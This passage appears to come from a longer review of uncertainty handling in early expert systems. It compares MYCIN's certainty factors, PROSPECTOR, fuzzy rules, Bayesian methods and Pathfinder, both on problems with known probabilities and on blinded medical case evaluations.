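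If a scheme makes the same mistake with every similar patient, a regret of 0.2 per patient adds up to 200 over a thousand patients. Incoherent probabilities can also make successive decisions undo each other. With a threshold of 0.5, the physician who gives 0.6 to both infection and its absence may start a drug on Monday, when someone asks about infection, and stop it on Tuesday, when someone asks about its absence. The patient then bears the burden of both changes, even though there is no new evidence and no one is betting against the physician.

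Early mistakes are especially harmful when they determine what evidence is gathered later. MYCIN's cut-off of 0.2 could have this effect, because an error in a rule's first condition could keep the program from gathering evidence on the others.

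## Comparisons on problems with known answers

The correct probabilities for real patients are unknown, so it is hard to measure how far an expert system's numbers are off. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers avoided this difficulty by inventing small problems for which they could compute the correct probabilities. Much of this work came from Ben Wise and Max Henrion at Carnegie Mellon University and from a group at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Their experiments help separate the error that an incoherent inference scheme adds from the error that rough inputs cause in any scheme.

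### What counts as the correct answer

If a user reports every finding as definitely present or definitely absent, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability. Expert systems also accept uncertain reports, which the theorem doesn't cover directly. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.6 with a shadow on the X-ray and 0.1 without one, and a radiologist is 70% sure that she sees a shadow. Jeffrey's rule weights the two probabilities by her confidence, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

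When several uncertain findings arrive together, most of the studies use minimum cross-entropy updating. Of all the distributions that give the findings their new probabilities, this method picks the one closest to the old distribution. The distance is the sum, over every combination of facts, of

new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

A program can find this distribution by applying Jeffrey's rule to each finding in turn and repeating until the probabilities settle. The method gives the same result as Bayes' theorem when the findings are definite, and the same result as Jeffrey's rule when there is one uncertain finding. When the rules don't fully determine the starting distribution, a companion principle, maximum entropy, picks the most even distribution that fits them.

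The main argument for this norm is a 1980 proof by John Shore and Rodney Johnson. They concluded that only this method meets a few consistency requirements, such as that the answer must be unique and must not depend on how the possibilities are labelled. Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from 1986, relies on the proof to justify the norm. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) doubts that such a derivation should raise anyone's confidence in the method.

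Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, later found an error in the proof. As *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) explains, Shore and Johnson had tacitly assumed that two parts of a system are independent whenever the information about them comes separately. Without that assumption, their requirements allow a whole family of methods. According to *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018), each member maximizes

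(Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for some positive q, and ordinary maximum entropy is the case where q approaches 1. Suppose all we know about two findings is that each has a probability of 0.7. Ordinary maximum entropy treats them as independent and gives 0.49 to both being present, while the member with q = 2 gives 0.45. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes the long debate that followed, in which Steve Pressé and collaborators defended the independence assumption.

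Minimum cross-entropy can also give odd answers. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular Red area. This should not change her probability of being in Blue territory, yet minimum cross-entropy raises it from 0.5 to 0.53. *Probability Update* (Grove, 2013) shows that ordinary conditioning can give the intuitive answer. As *Updating Probabilities* (2014) describes, it does this with a richer set of possibilities that includes the messages headquarters might send.

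An "error" in these experiments therefore measures distance from one defensible answer. The correct answer is not in dispute when findings are definite, but most of the test inputs were uncertain reports. A gap of 0.02 between two schemes may mean little, but the choice of norm can't easily explain an error of 0.3.

### Rules that push the wrong way

The fuzzy minimum rule is correct for conditions that are as strongly correlated as possible. Wise and Henrion found that fuzzy chaining makes the same assumption. For a rule "if A, then B", this assumption means that B never happens without A, so the program multiplies the strength of the rule by the probability of A. Suppose that B has a probability of 0.3 when A is true and 0.5 when A is false. If new evidence raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of B should fall from 0.46 to 0.34, but the fuzzy rule raises it from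 0.06 to 0.24.

MYCIN's arithmetic produced a different reversal. When the evidence had made a rule's condition less probable than it was at the start, strengthening the rule could lower the probability of its conclusion. Wise and Henrion add that this doesn't happen if all the prior probabilities are very small, as they may be in some applications.

They also tried a set of 11 rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor. In the test for which they give figures, the average error on the intermediate conclusions was 0.36 for fuzzy rules, 0.24 for MYCIN and 0.08 for a probability scheme that assumes independence. On the final conclusions, the independence scheme's average error rose to 0.34, while the errors of MYCIN and the fuzzy rules shrank. MYCIN's squared error, for example, fell from 0.065 to 0.044. MYCIN's improvement counts a little against Adams's view that short chains protected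 the program, though it comes from a single set of rules.

Wise's 1986 experiment was much broader. It ran six schemes on 36 small rule sets of one to twelve rules each. Each input took one of four probabilities, close to 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, and Wise tested every combination, which made 16 to 256 trials per rule set. Wise scored squared error on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the norm, 0 is as good as random guessing and -1 is the worst possible answer.

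Wise reports results for six of the eight groups of rule sets. MYCIN's average ranged from 0.998 down to 0.517, and even at the lowest average its squared error was about half that of random guessing. A simplified probability scheme that assumes conditional independence had the highest worst-case average, 0.643. The other three schemes (PROSPECTOR, fuzzy sets and PULS) averaged no better than random guessing on at least some rule sets. However, Wise also found individual situations where MYCIN did worse than guessing.

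MYCIN scored lowest on a rule set where several rules support one conclusion and their findings are conditionally independent, even though its combining rule should suit that kind of problem. It did poorly because, as in Heckerman's social-work example, it ignored rules whose premises looked false. Under probability theory, if A makes C more likely, the absence of A must make C less likely. Wise built a repaired version that also responds to negative premises, and it scored 0.997 on this rule set.

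On other rule sets, the repair made scores much worse, because the first fault had masked a second one, the minimum rule for "and" premises. For one rule with three conditions, MYCIN had scored 0.994 and the repaired version scored 0.128. The repaired version's lowest score on any rule set was 0.011, barely better than guessing.

Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, each with a prior probability of 0.5, so the premise has a probability of 0.125. New evidence raises two of the conditions to 0.95 and lowers the third to 0.35. This raises the probability of the premise to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.32, so the conclusion should become more probable too. MYCIN uses only the third condition's certainty factor, -0.3, and so treats the premise as less likely than before. The original program then leaves the conclusion unchanged, and the repaired program does worse by lowering it.

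Good results from an incoherent scheme can therefore depend on a balance between its faults, and fixing one of them on theoretical grounds may upset that balance. In MYCIN the faults did not fully offset each other. Wise reanalysed figures that MYCIN's designers had published to compare certainty factors with correct probabilities, and found that the program responded to evidence on average only 51% as strongly as it should have. Wise attributes this mainly to the rules for "and", "or" and chaining, and suggests working on those before the rule for combining evidence, which had attracted more intellectual interest.

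### PROSPECTOR before and after tuning

PROSPECTOR was closer to probability theory but still made large errors on some problems. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) generated 800 random problems with two findings and one conclusion, then threw out 661 because the findings behaved counterintuitively. For example, one finding might support the conclusion while the two together counted against it. PROSPECTOR was often wrong by more than 0.5 on such problems. The jelly-bean problem, where one black and one white bean prove what neither colour alone supports, is of this kind.

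PROSPECTOR was quite accurate on the remaining 139 problems, each with 25 combinations of reported probabilities. Its average error was 0.014 when the findings were independent and 0.022 when they were not, and the largest error on each problem averaged 0.055 and 0.083 respectively. But errors grew as the evidence became stronger, which is when a user would most want to rely on it.

Yadrick and colleagues describe a case that resembles parts of PROSPECTOR's real mineral networks. The conclusion's probability starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.60 with the first finding alone, 0.70 with the second alone and 0.95 with both. The findings are independent and rare, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. If a geologist is certain of both, PROSPECTOR's formula gives 0.985, close enough to 0.95. If the geologist gives each finding a probability of 0.5, the correct answer is 0.57 and the formula gives 0.84.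 The program first calculates that each half-certain finding alone would raise the conclusion's probability to between 0.3 and 0.4, then multiplies the two increases in the odds as if they were separate pieces of solid evidence.

These tests took every parameter from its formal definition. Builders of real systems didn't work like that. They adjusted the numbers until the program gave good answers, and a fair comparison should let each scheme do the same. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore generated 109 random problems with two findings and one conclusion. For each problem, a search procedure adjusted every scheme's parameters to bring its answers as close as possible to the norm over 25 settings of the evidence. The error is the root mean squared difference that remained:

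| Scheme | Parameters | Average error | Error on its worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.0483 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.0479 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.0473 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.0063 | 0.036 |

The linear equation adds a constant and a weight for each finding, and the group included it as a baseline they expected to come last. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did no better, and they failed on the same problems, with errors that correlated at 0.96 and 0.99 with those of the linear equation.

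The independence model stores one probability of the conclusion for each of the four combinations of findings. It weights each combination by multiplying the reported probabilities, which assumes that the two findings are independent among all cases. (The simplified scheme in Wise's 1986 experiment assumed conditional independence instead.) The model is coherent, although its independence assumption was usually false.

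A simple condition predicts where the other three go wrong. They can all fit a problem well if the effects of the findings add up:

P(C | both) = P(C | first only) + P(C | second only) − P(C | neither)

Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.1 when its temperature and pressure are normal, 0.2 when only one of them is high, and 0.9 when both are. The right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the gap is 0.6. In the study, the remaining error was close to 0.12 times this gap for all three schemes, or about 0.07 for this machine. The extra parameters in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did not help because the schemes behaved as if they had only three parameters. The independence model has a fourth parameter, which can be set directly to 0.9.

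The group tuned and scored each scheme on the same 25 settings, so these are the smallest errors each could achieve, and a builder with a few dozen real cases would do worse. PROSPECTOR had the most parameters, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the ranking. The choice of norm probably favours the independence model somewhat, because minimum cross-entropy gives the same formula when findings are independent. But a failure of additivity also causes errors when findings are definite, where the norm is not in dispute.

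Perhaps PROSPECTOR lost because random problems violate its own assumption of conditional independence. Wise (2013), in *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, tested this by adding a second set of problems that satisfied the assumption exactly. The scores here are 1 for a perfect match, 0 for doing as well as the linear equation and -1 for ignoring the evidence:

| Scheme | Random problems | Problems that suit PROSPECTOR |
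|---|---|---|
| PROSPECTOR | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Independence model | 0.86 | 0.90 |

PROSPECTOR improved, but it still did worse than the independence model, whose assumption was now badly wrong. PROSPECTOR's assumptions were correct, so all of its remaining error came from its approximate formula for uncertain findings. The independence model calculated exactly from a false assumption, so in this experiment PROSPECTOR's incoherent formula did more harm than the false assumption. The result covers only problems with two findings, and Wise notes that nobody knew whether errors would cancel or compound over many rules.

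*The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* reports similar results over a broad range of problems. For every method studied, it identifies situations in which performance drops sharply, and it advises caution with some of the expert-system software then on sale.

### Sixty people and a faulty machine

Defenders of MYCIN's approach could reply that accuracy after perfect tuning is irrelevant. They had argued that certainty factors were easier for people to understand, so experts would make fewer mistakes with them. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 60 volunteers from McDonnell Douglas.

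The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. It was the machine described above, with a fault probability of 0.9 when both readings are high and 0.2 or less otherwise. The computer displayed readings, the volunteer guessed "malfunction" or "working", and the computer gave the right answer. Training went on until the volunteer got about 85% right over 20 trials, which is close to the best possible. Each then built an expert system for the same machine using one of six schemes, with ten people per scheme, and could test and revise it until satisfied. Finally, every system diagnosed thirty new cases. The proportions of correct diagnoses were:

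| Scheme | Readings agree | Readings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear equation | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When both readings were normal or both were high, the choice of scheme made no significant difference. When one was high and the other normal, the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems did worse than a coin toss, although always answering "working" would have been right about 80% of the time.

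The builders knew this, since in training the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR groups had been no more likely than the others to guess "malfunction" on conflicting readings. Vaughan and colleagues traced the failure to the strengths people gave their rules. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average strength for a high pressure with a normal temperature was 0.81 in EMYCIN and 0.80 in PROSPECTOR, compared with 0.43 in the independence model. EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those that relied on the defaults.

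Vaughan and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to tune these systems for agreeing and conflicting readings at the same time. The arithmetic bears them out. Suppose a builder writes one EMYCIN rule for each of the four possible readings and chooses the factors so that the system is exactly right whenever the readings agree. The machine has a fault 41% of the time overall, and with MYCIN's original definitions, the factors come to 0.588 for each high reading and -0.506 for each normal one. When the readings conflict, the revised combining rule gives

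(0.588 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.166

which corresponds to a fault probability of 0.51, when the correct value is 0.2. The system announces a malfunction. To avoid this, the builder needs a rule that applies only when both readings are high. Some people evidently found a way, because each of the six schemes produced at least one very accurate system. The independence model makes it easier by asking for each combination separately.

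This weakness matters more when the evidence conflicts often. Conflicting readings make up 30% of cases for this machine, so at the accuracies in the table, an EMYCIN system would get 72% of cases right and an independence model 83%. If only 5% of cases were conflicting, the EMYCIN system would get 87% right and the independence model 86%. A test on typical cases, in which most findings point the same way, could easily miss the weakness.

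The experiment's task had only two findings, the experts had learned it in just one session, and ten systems per scheme is a small sample. Vaughan and colleagues also suggest that people may be able to state only simple relations in complicated fields, in which case the disadvantage of rules might disappear. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that certainty factors make up for their inaccuracy by being easier to use.

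### Rough numbers in a coherent system

A rough estimate is a different fault from an incoherent rule. A physician who believes a symptom occurs in 70% of patients with a disease, when the true figure is 60%, can still combine her probabilities correctly. Several studies kept the calculations coherent and added random errors to the inputs, so they measure only the effect of rough estimates.

Lehner (2013), in *Robust Inference Policies*, used 1,000 random problems with one hypothesis and four findings. He replaced each correct probability with a random value from a window around it, and compared methods that used these distorted inputs. Full Bayes takes every dependence between the findings into account, simple Bayes ignores them, and a tally just counts strong evidence for and against. The Brier scores were:

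| Width of the window | Full Bayes | Simple Bayes | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.121 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| 1.2 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.239 |

With large errors, both Bayesian methods did worse than the tally, and worse than answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. Full Bayes was still the best at telling true hypotheses from false ones in this comparison, but it was overconfident. Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, repeated the test with the largest of these errors and seven findings. When the hypothesis was true, full Bayes gave it a probability below 0.11 in 16% of cases, while a tally that allowed for dependence between findings did so in 0.2%. The tally was also very underconfident, giving a true hypothesis more than 0.89 in only 1% of cases, compared with 40% for full Bayes.

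Lehner concluded that squared error is a poor measure because his measures disagreed. That seems too strong. Full Bayes is the better choice for a user who only needs a ranking, even with bad inputs, but a user who multiplies the probabilities by losses will make worse decisions because of the overconfidence that the Brier score detects. The inputs were coherent throughout, and this did not prevent the overconfidence.

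The kind of error matters as well as its size. Pathfinder, a belief network for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, correctly diagnosed 98.3% of 60 classic cases. Ng and Abramson added random noise to its conditional probabilities in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013, first presented in 1990). Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 lowered accuracy to 90%, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it to 61%.

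The noise in Ng and Abramson's first study also changed probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which stand for things the expert considered certain. If a disease never produces a particular finding, that finding rules it out, but replacing the 0 with even a tiny probability makes the disease possible again. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder: A Follow-up Study* (Ng and Abramson, 2013) corrected this by leaving those values alone and adding the noise to the logarithm of the odds, which changes probabilities near 0 or 1 less than those in the middle. Pathfinder then got 96.3% right with noise of 0.1 and 90.3% with noise of 0.25. Noise of 0.1 on this scale is mild, since it typically moves a probability of 0.5 only to about 0.475 or 0.525.

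The largest study of this kind used belief networks for liver and bile diseases. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) found in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* that even large amounts of noise in the probabilities reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the noise experiment and look for the reason for this result in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* They built 273 versions of three networks, with between 42 and 245 variables, and ran 291,200 tests on cases generated from the full network. Even their lowest noise level typically multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29.

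The effect is small partly because many of the correct answers were close to 0 or 1, where noise changes little. Another reason is that performance was measured by the average probability that the network gave to the truth, which can be the same for a steady system and an erratic one. Suppose the correct probability of a disease is 0.7. One system always reports 0.7, and another reports 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.58. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score distinguishes them, with scores of 0.21 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

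Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a proper scoring rule, but they still infer that if noise doesn't harm the diagnosis, it shouldn't harm the decision. The example contradicts this. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the physician should treat when the probability of disease is above 0.5. With the erratic system, she would withhold treatment half the time, for an average regret of 0.2 per patient.

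Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also criticized the averaging. They argued that the comparisons may hold only for moderate noise, because at very high levels most of the noisy probabilities end up near 0 or 1. They recommended checking whether the most probable causes stay in the same order. Some of their networks for diagnosing aircraft systems were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

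Even the favourable results are weak support for certainty factors, because every noisy network still followed the laws of probability and its structure still recorded which findings depend on which. Henrion and colleagues make a related point, that rough numbers can be separated from simplified structure in a belief network but are hard to tell apart from it in a heuristic scheme. Their finding suggests that an expert who gets the structure right can often make do with rough numbers. In the tuning experiments, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR had the best numbers a search could find, but the structure of their rules still limited their performance.

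## Expert systems tested on medical cases

Researchers also tested whole expert systems on real medical cases to see whether they gave good advice. But good advice can come from several sources, including the rules that experts supplied, the facts entered about the patient, and a choice of treatment that tolerates some error. A test shows the effect of the inference scheme only if it compares two schemes using the same knowledge and the same patients.

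### MYCIN against nine human prescribers

MYCIN's best-known test is a blinded comparison with physicians. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose difficult and varied cases, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. In six of the ten, the smear of spinal fluid showed no organism, so the choice of drug had to depend on the clinical picture.

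MYCIN worked from a written summary of each case up to the start of treatment. Eight people at Stanford prescribed from the same summaries: five specialists on the infectious-diseases faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a ninth human prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each case. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that one came from a computer program. Each specialist marked a prescription as equivalent to his or her own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

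| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The nine human prescribers scored between 30% and 62.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and with only ten cases that gap could easily be due to chance. The result supports the more modest claim that a program with incoherent arithmetic advised about as well as specialists.

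MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, but the evaluators often disagreed with one another. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four evaluators. The other four rejected that choice because they wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. MYCIN failed to win a majority in two more cases, where it again prescribed penicillin and most evaluators preferred a combination of two drugs. MYCIN generally prescribed few drugs. Both MYCIN and the hospital's physicians covered every treatable organism, but the physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

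The evaluation did not test the effect of the certainty factors separately from the rest of the program. In the book version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu and colleagues offer four reasons for the program's success. Its rules covered meningitis in more detail than most physicians know, it consistently took rare diseases into account, it reflected experienced clinicians' sense of which findings matter, and it was up to date. One case called for a drug regimen that physicians could then find only in recent issues of specialist journals. All four reasons concern medical knowledge and its systematic use. The evaluation did not include a version of MYCIN with the same rules and coherent arithmetic, which might have scored 50% or 80%.

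### Coarser certainty factors

Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper came closer to testing the numbers themselves. In 1979 they reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes. With five intervals, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They did not change the rest of the program, including the revised combining rule and the practice of ending the list of organisms at the largest gap.

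The last column of the table shows how rounding to the nearest value affects factors of 0.8 and 0.2, since the experts' numbers clustered around those two values.

| Intervals | Cases with a different organism list | Cases with a different treatment | 0.8 and 0.2 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
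| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 and 0 |

The two finest scales were a milder test than they look, because they left the most common values unchanged. The organism lists that did change must have depended on less common values, perhaps the factors of 0.05 and 0.1 that Victor Yu had favoured in the meningitis rules. The coarsest scale was a severe test, because it made a typical strong rule conclusive and gave a typical weak rule no weight, yet seven of the ten patients still got the same treatment.

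Over the 50 runs, the organism list changed 20 times and the treatment five times. Yu would probably have expected more changes, because when Clancey said in 1976 that the program was insensitive to its certainty factors, Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules. He was partly right about the organisms, but the treatment changed much less often.

MYCIN's builders concluded that the certainty factors could shift by about 0.2 without much effect. Clancey and Cooper's experiment tested rough inputs but kept the combining rule, the minimum rule and the multiplication along chains, so it is more like adding noise to a belief network than comparing inference schemes. It provides only indirect evidence about the arithmetic. If three out of four altered organism lists lead to the same drugs, then errors from a faulty formula also have a fair chance of disappearing when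 the drugs are chosen, although a formula that always errs in the same direction might do more damage than rounding.

### How the task protected the treatment

The builders say the treatments stayed steady because a single drug covers many organisms. If an error drops one organism from the list and adds another, the prescription stays the same as long as the drug works against both. The evidence also overlapped. In one of the ten cases, a purple rash was an important clue to meningococcal meningitis, but Yu and colleagues point out that MYCIN would have treated for that disease without the rash, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

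The numbers were also tuned to the program. In a 1976 email, team member Carli Scott described how Yu had worked. He first adjusted the factors of various rules until they gave sensible results with the combining formula and the 0.2 cut-off. Once he had a scale that worked, he kept to it, and when the program gave poor advice, he looked for missing medical information instead of changing the numbers.

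Yu's colleagues saw the risk in this. Bruce Buchanan expected the team to improve the calculus soon and did not want the rules to depend on the current one. Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the program's performance. Yu replied that his fixed scale made this easier than it had been with the older rules for blood infections. Adding an outsider's rule to those would probably make the system malfunction. If so, MYCIN earned its good record with rules that had been fitted to its arithmetic. That record is weak evidence of how well the same arithmetic would work with numbers from people who did not know how the program would combine them.

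Certainty factors also partly reflected how harmful a mistake would be, so *Pseudomonas* got extra weight. One rule suggested treating burn patients for it but left out several other organisms that can infect burns. Other rules applied only when *Pseudomonas* was already on the program's list of possible organisms, and they raised its factor further if the patient had a characteristic skin lesion. Such rules let the program re-examine a dangerous organism it had listed on slight evidence.

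Adjusting the numbers in this way makes sense when the program has a single cut-off. If missing an organism is nineteen times as bad as treating for it needlessly, the program should treat whenever the organism's probability is above 0.05, but MYCIN uses a cut-off of 0.2 for every organism. An expert who wants the program to treat at a probability of 0.06 therefore has to give the organism a factor above 0.2. That factor is more than three times too high as a degree of belief, but it leads the program to the correct decision.

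The instruction is correct only for the losses the expert had in mind. If the patient is allergic to the usual drug, or a safer drug comes onto the market, the threshold changes. A physician would then need the original 0.06 to compare with the new threshold, and nobody can recover it from the factor. The factors also distort comparisons between organisms, because a harmless organism with equally strong evidence would have a lower factor.

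MYCIN's team knew about this confusion. Scott's notes distinguish a parameter for the organism's identity from another for the organisms that treatment should cover. Buchanan wanted the team to separate the two as soon as possible, partly to clarify what the program based its recommendations on. A cut-off suits the decision about whether to cover an organism, which has to be yes or no.

The losses hidden in the certainty factors limit what the blinded evaluation can show about belief. The evaluators judged prescriptions, which depend on both probabilities and losses. A certainty factor could measure the evidence badly and still contribute to an acceptable prescription, because its author had deliberately distorted it to account for losses.

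### Three schemes for the same lymph nodes

Pathfinder, the system for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, was run with two methods of handling uncertainty, a comparison that MYCIN's evaluation lacked. Its builders, who by Heckerman's account knew little about uncertain reasoning at the time, first used their own method based on Dempster's rule. They later switched to simple Bayes without telling Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the program's knowledge. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

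Heckerman followed up this anecdote with a formal experiment in 1988, reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. It compared simple Bayes, odds-likelihood updating with the results rescaled to add up to 1, and the original method, which Heckerman calls naive Dempster-Shafer. Of these, odds-likelihood updating is the closest to the likelihood-ratio form of MYCIN's combining rule. All three methods used Nathwani's estimates of how common each of 51 diseases is and how often each disease produces each feature seen under the microscope.

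The cases came from a library of slides that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Heckerman drew 26 at random, with no diagnosis occurring twice, and a pathology resident recorded every notable feature. Heckerman dropped two cases because the recorded features confused Nathwani and led both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating to give every disease a probability of zero. For each of the remaining 24, Nathwani estimated the diseases' probabilities from the resident's list. He then saw the output of the three schemes in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his probabilities again. These second probabilities served as the gold standard.

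To measure the harm from a wrong diagnosis, Heckerman asked Nathwani how bad it would be to have one disease and be diagnosed with another. The harm was measured in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million risk of immediate, painless death. Nathwani valued a micromort at $10 and would pay $100 to avoid several weeks of needless antibiotics, so a misdiagnosis that led to them counted as ten micromorts. Missing a case of Hodgkin's disease was far worse, because the delay would reduce the chance of a cure from 90% to less than 20%.

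| Scheme | Diagnoses that match the gold standard | Average extra loss (micromorts) | Nathwani's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Nathwani preferred the probabilities from simple Bayes, but using them instead of those from odds-likelihood updating would not have improved patients' outcomes. The evidence in most cases was too one-sided for the difference to matter. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on a group of diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. Odds-likelihood updating flattens such a distribution, as in the example with twenty findings, but a disease that falls from 0.97 to 0.60 still ranks first. The resident had also recorded every notable feature at the start, so the schemes rarely had to work with little evidence.

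The scoring also protected odds-likelihood updating, because Heckerman took the disease with the highest number as each scheme's diagnosis. He also tried choosing the diagnosis with the smallest expected loss, but only for simple Bayes, since only simple Bayes produced legitimate probabilities. This reduced its extra loss slightly, from 831 to 811 micromorts. He never multiplied the flattened numbers by losses. If he had, a rare but deadly disease with an inflated probability might have displaced the correct diagnosis.

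In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the output of odds-likelihood updating. Some features in the knowledge base still depended on one another, so simple Bayes counted the same evidence more than once and gave overconfident results. Odds-likelihood updating also counted it more than once, but it tended to flatten the results, which partly offset the error. Wise had also found one fault masking the effects of another in simulations of MYCIN.

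The sample of 24 cases was small, and effectively smaller because Heckerman weighted each case by how common its true disease is, so a few common diseases could dominate the averages. The standard deviation of the extra loss was 4,078 micromorts, about five times the average, because most diagnoses caused no extra loss and a few caused a great deal. Even the difference between the ratings of 8.52 and 7.33 was only weakly significant, at the 0.07 level. The tie at 831 shows that the incoherent scheme could be harmless on cases like these, but a few different patients might have broken the tie.

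### The fault in the third scheme

The naive Dempster-Shafer method was clearly worse. Its average loss of 10,587 micromorts amounts to an extra risk of death of about 1% for each patient. The method applied Dempster's rule to the wrong inputs, so this result is not a test of Dempster-Shafer theory itself.

For each finding, the program calculated the probability of a disease given that finding alone, and treated the result as new support for the disease. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.2 and the patient has ten features that are equally common in every disease. These features carry no information, so the probability should stay at 0.2. The method counts the prior ten times and gives the disease a score of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 before rescaling. It also has no way to count evidence against a disease. A feature that never occurs with the disease should rule it out, but the method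 records zero support and leaves the score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault hurt performance more. Dempster's rule can handle evidence against a disease if the program supplies it.

The formula is also MYCIN's combining rule for favourable findings, with P(h|e) in place of the certainty factor. This suggests that MYCIN was open to the same error, because its experts had something like P(h|e) in mind when they chose their factors, and they wrote relatively few rules with negative factors. MYCIN avoided the same trouble because its experts wrote rules for findings they considered informative and could adjust the factors to suit the program. Most organisms also started with a small probability. With a prior of 0.01, ten uninformative findings would raise the score only to about 0.10. The formula can therefore be tolerable when experts have fitted the numbers to it, but disastrous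 when a program calculates them mechanically.

### Better structure or better numbers

Simple Bayes obeys the laws of probability, but its independence assumption was false for lymph node diagnosis. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared it with a belief network that represented the dependencies. Over 53 new cases, the average loss was 340 micromorts with simple Bayes and 16 with the network. The best diagnosis matched the gold standard in 47 cases with simple Bayes and 50 with the network. At $20 per micromort, the value Nathwani gave this time, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient, although with so few cases the difference was again only weakly significant.

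The more accurate model accounts for only part of this difference. Heckerman and Nathwani reviewed the 12 cases in which Nathwani had rated the network's output much higher. The pathologist who examined the slides had recorded features that depended on one another in only three of them. In five others, the network did better because it had better probabilities. For example, Nathwani had assessed the colour of a cell's interior given the type of cell, which he found easier to judge than an average over all types. His knowledge had also improved since he built the first version. A comparison of two inference models can therefore be largely a test of the knowledge in them.

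The choice of gold standard can also hide a real difference. Heckerman and Nathwani used Nathwani's probabilities as the standard because the true diagnosis had proved unworkable. In an earlier study that used the true disease, a non-expert's mistakes in reading the slides completely obscured the difference between the two versions. Using experts to read the slides did not help, because they tend to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly features that confirm it, and both versions do well on such one-sided evidence.
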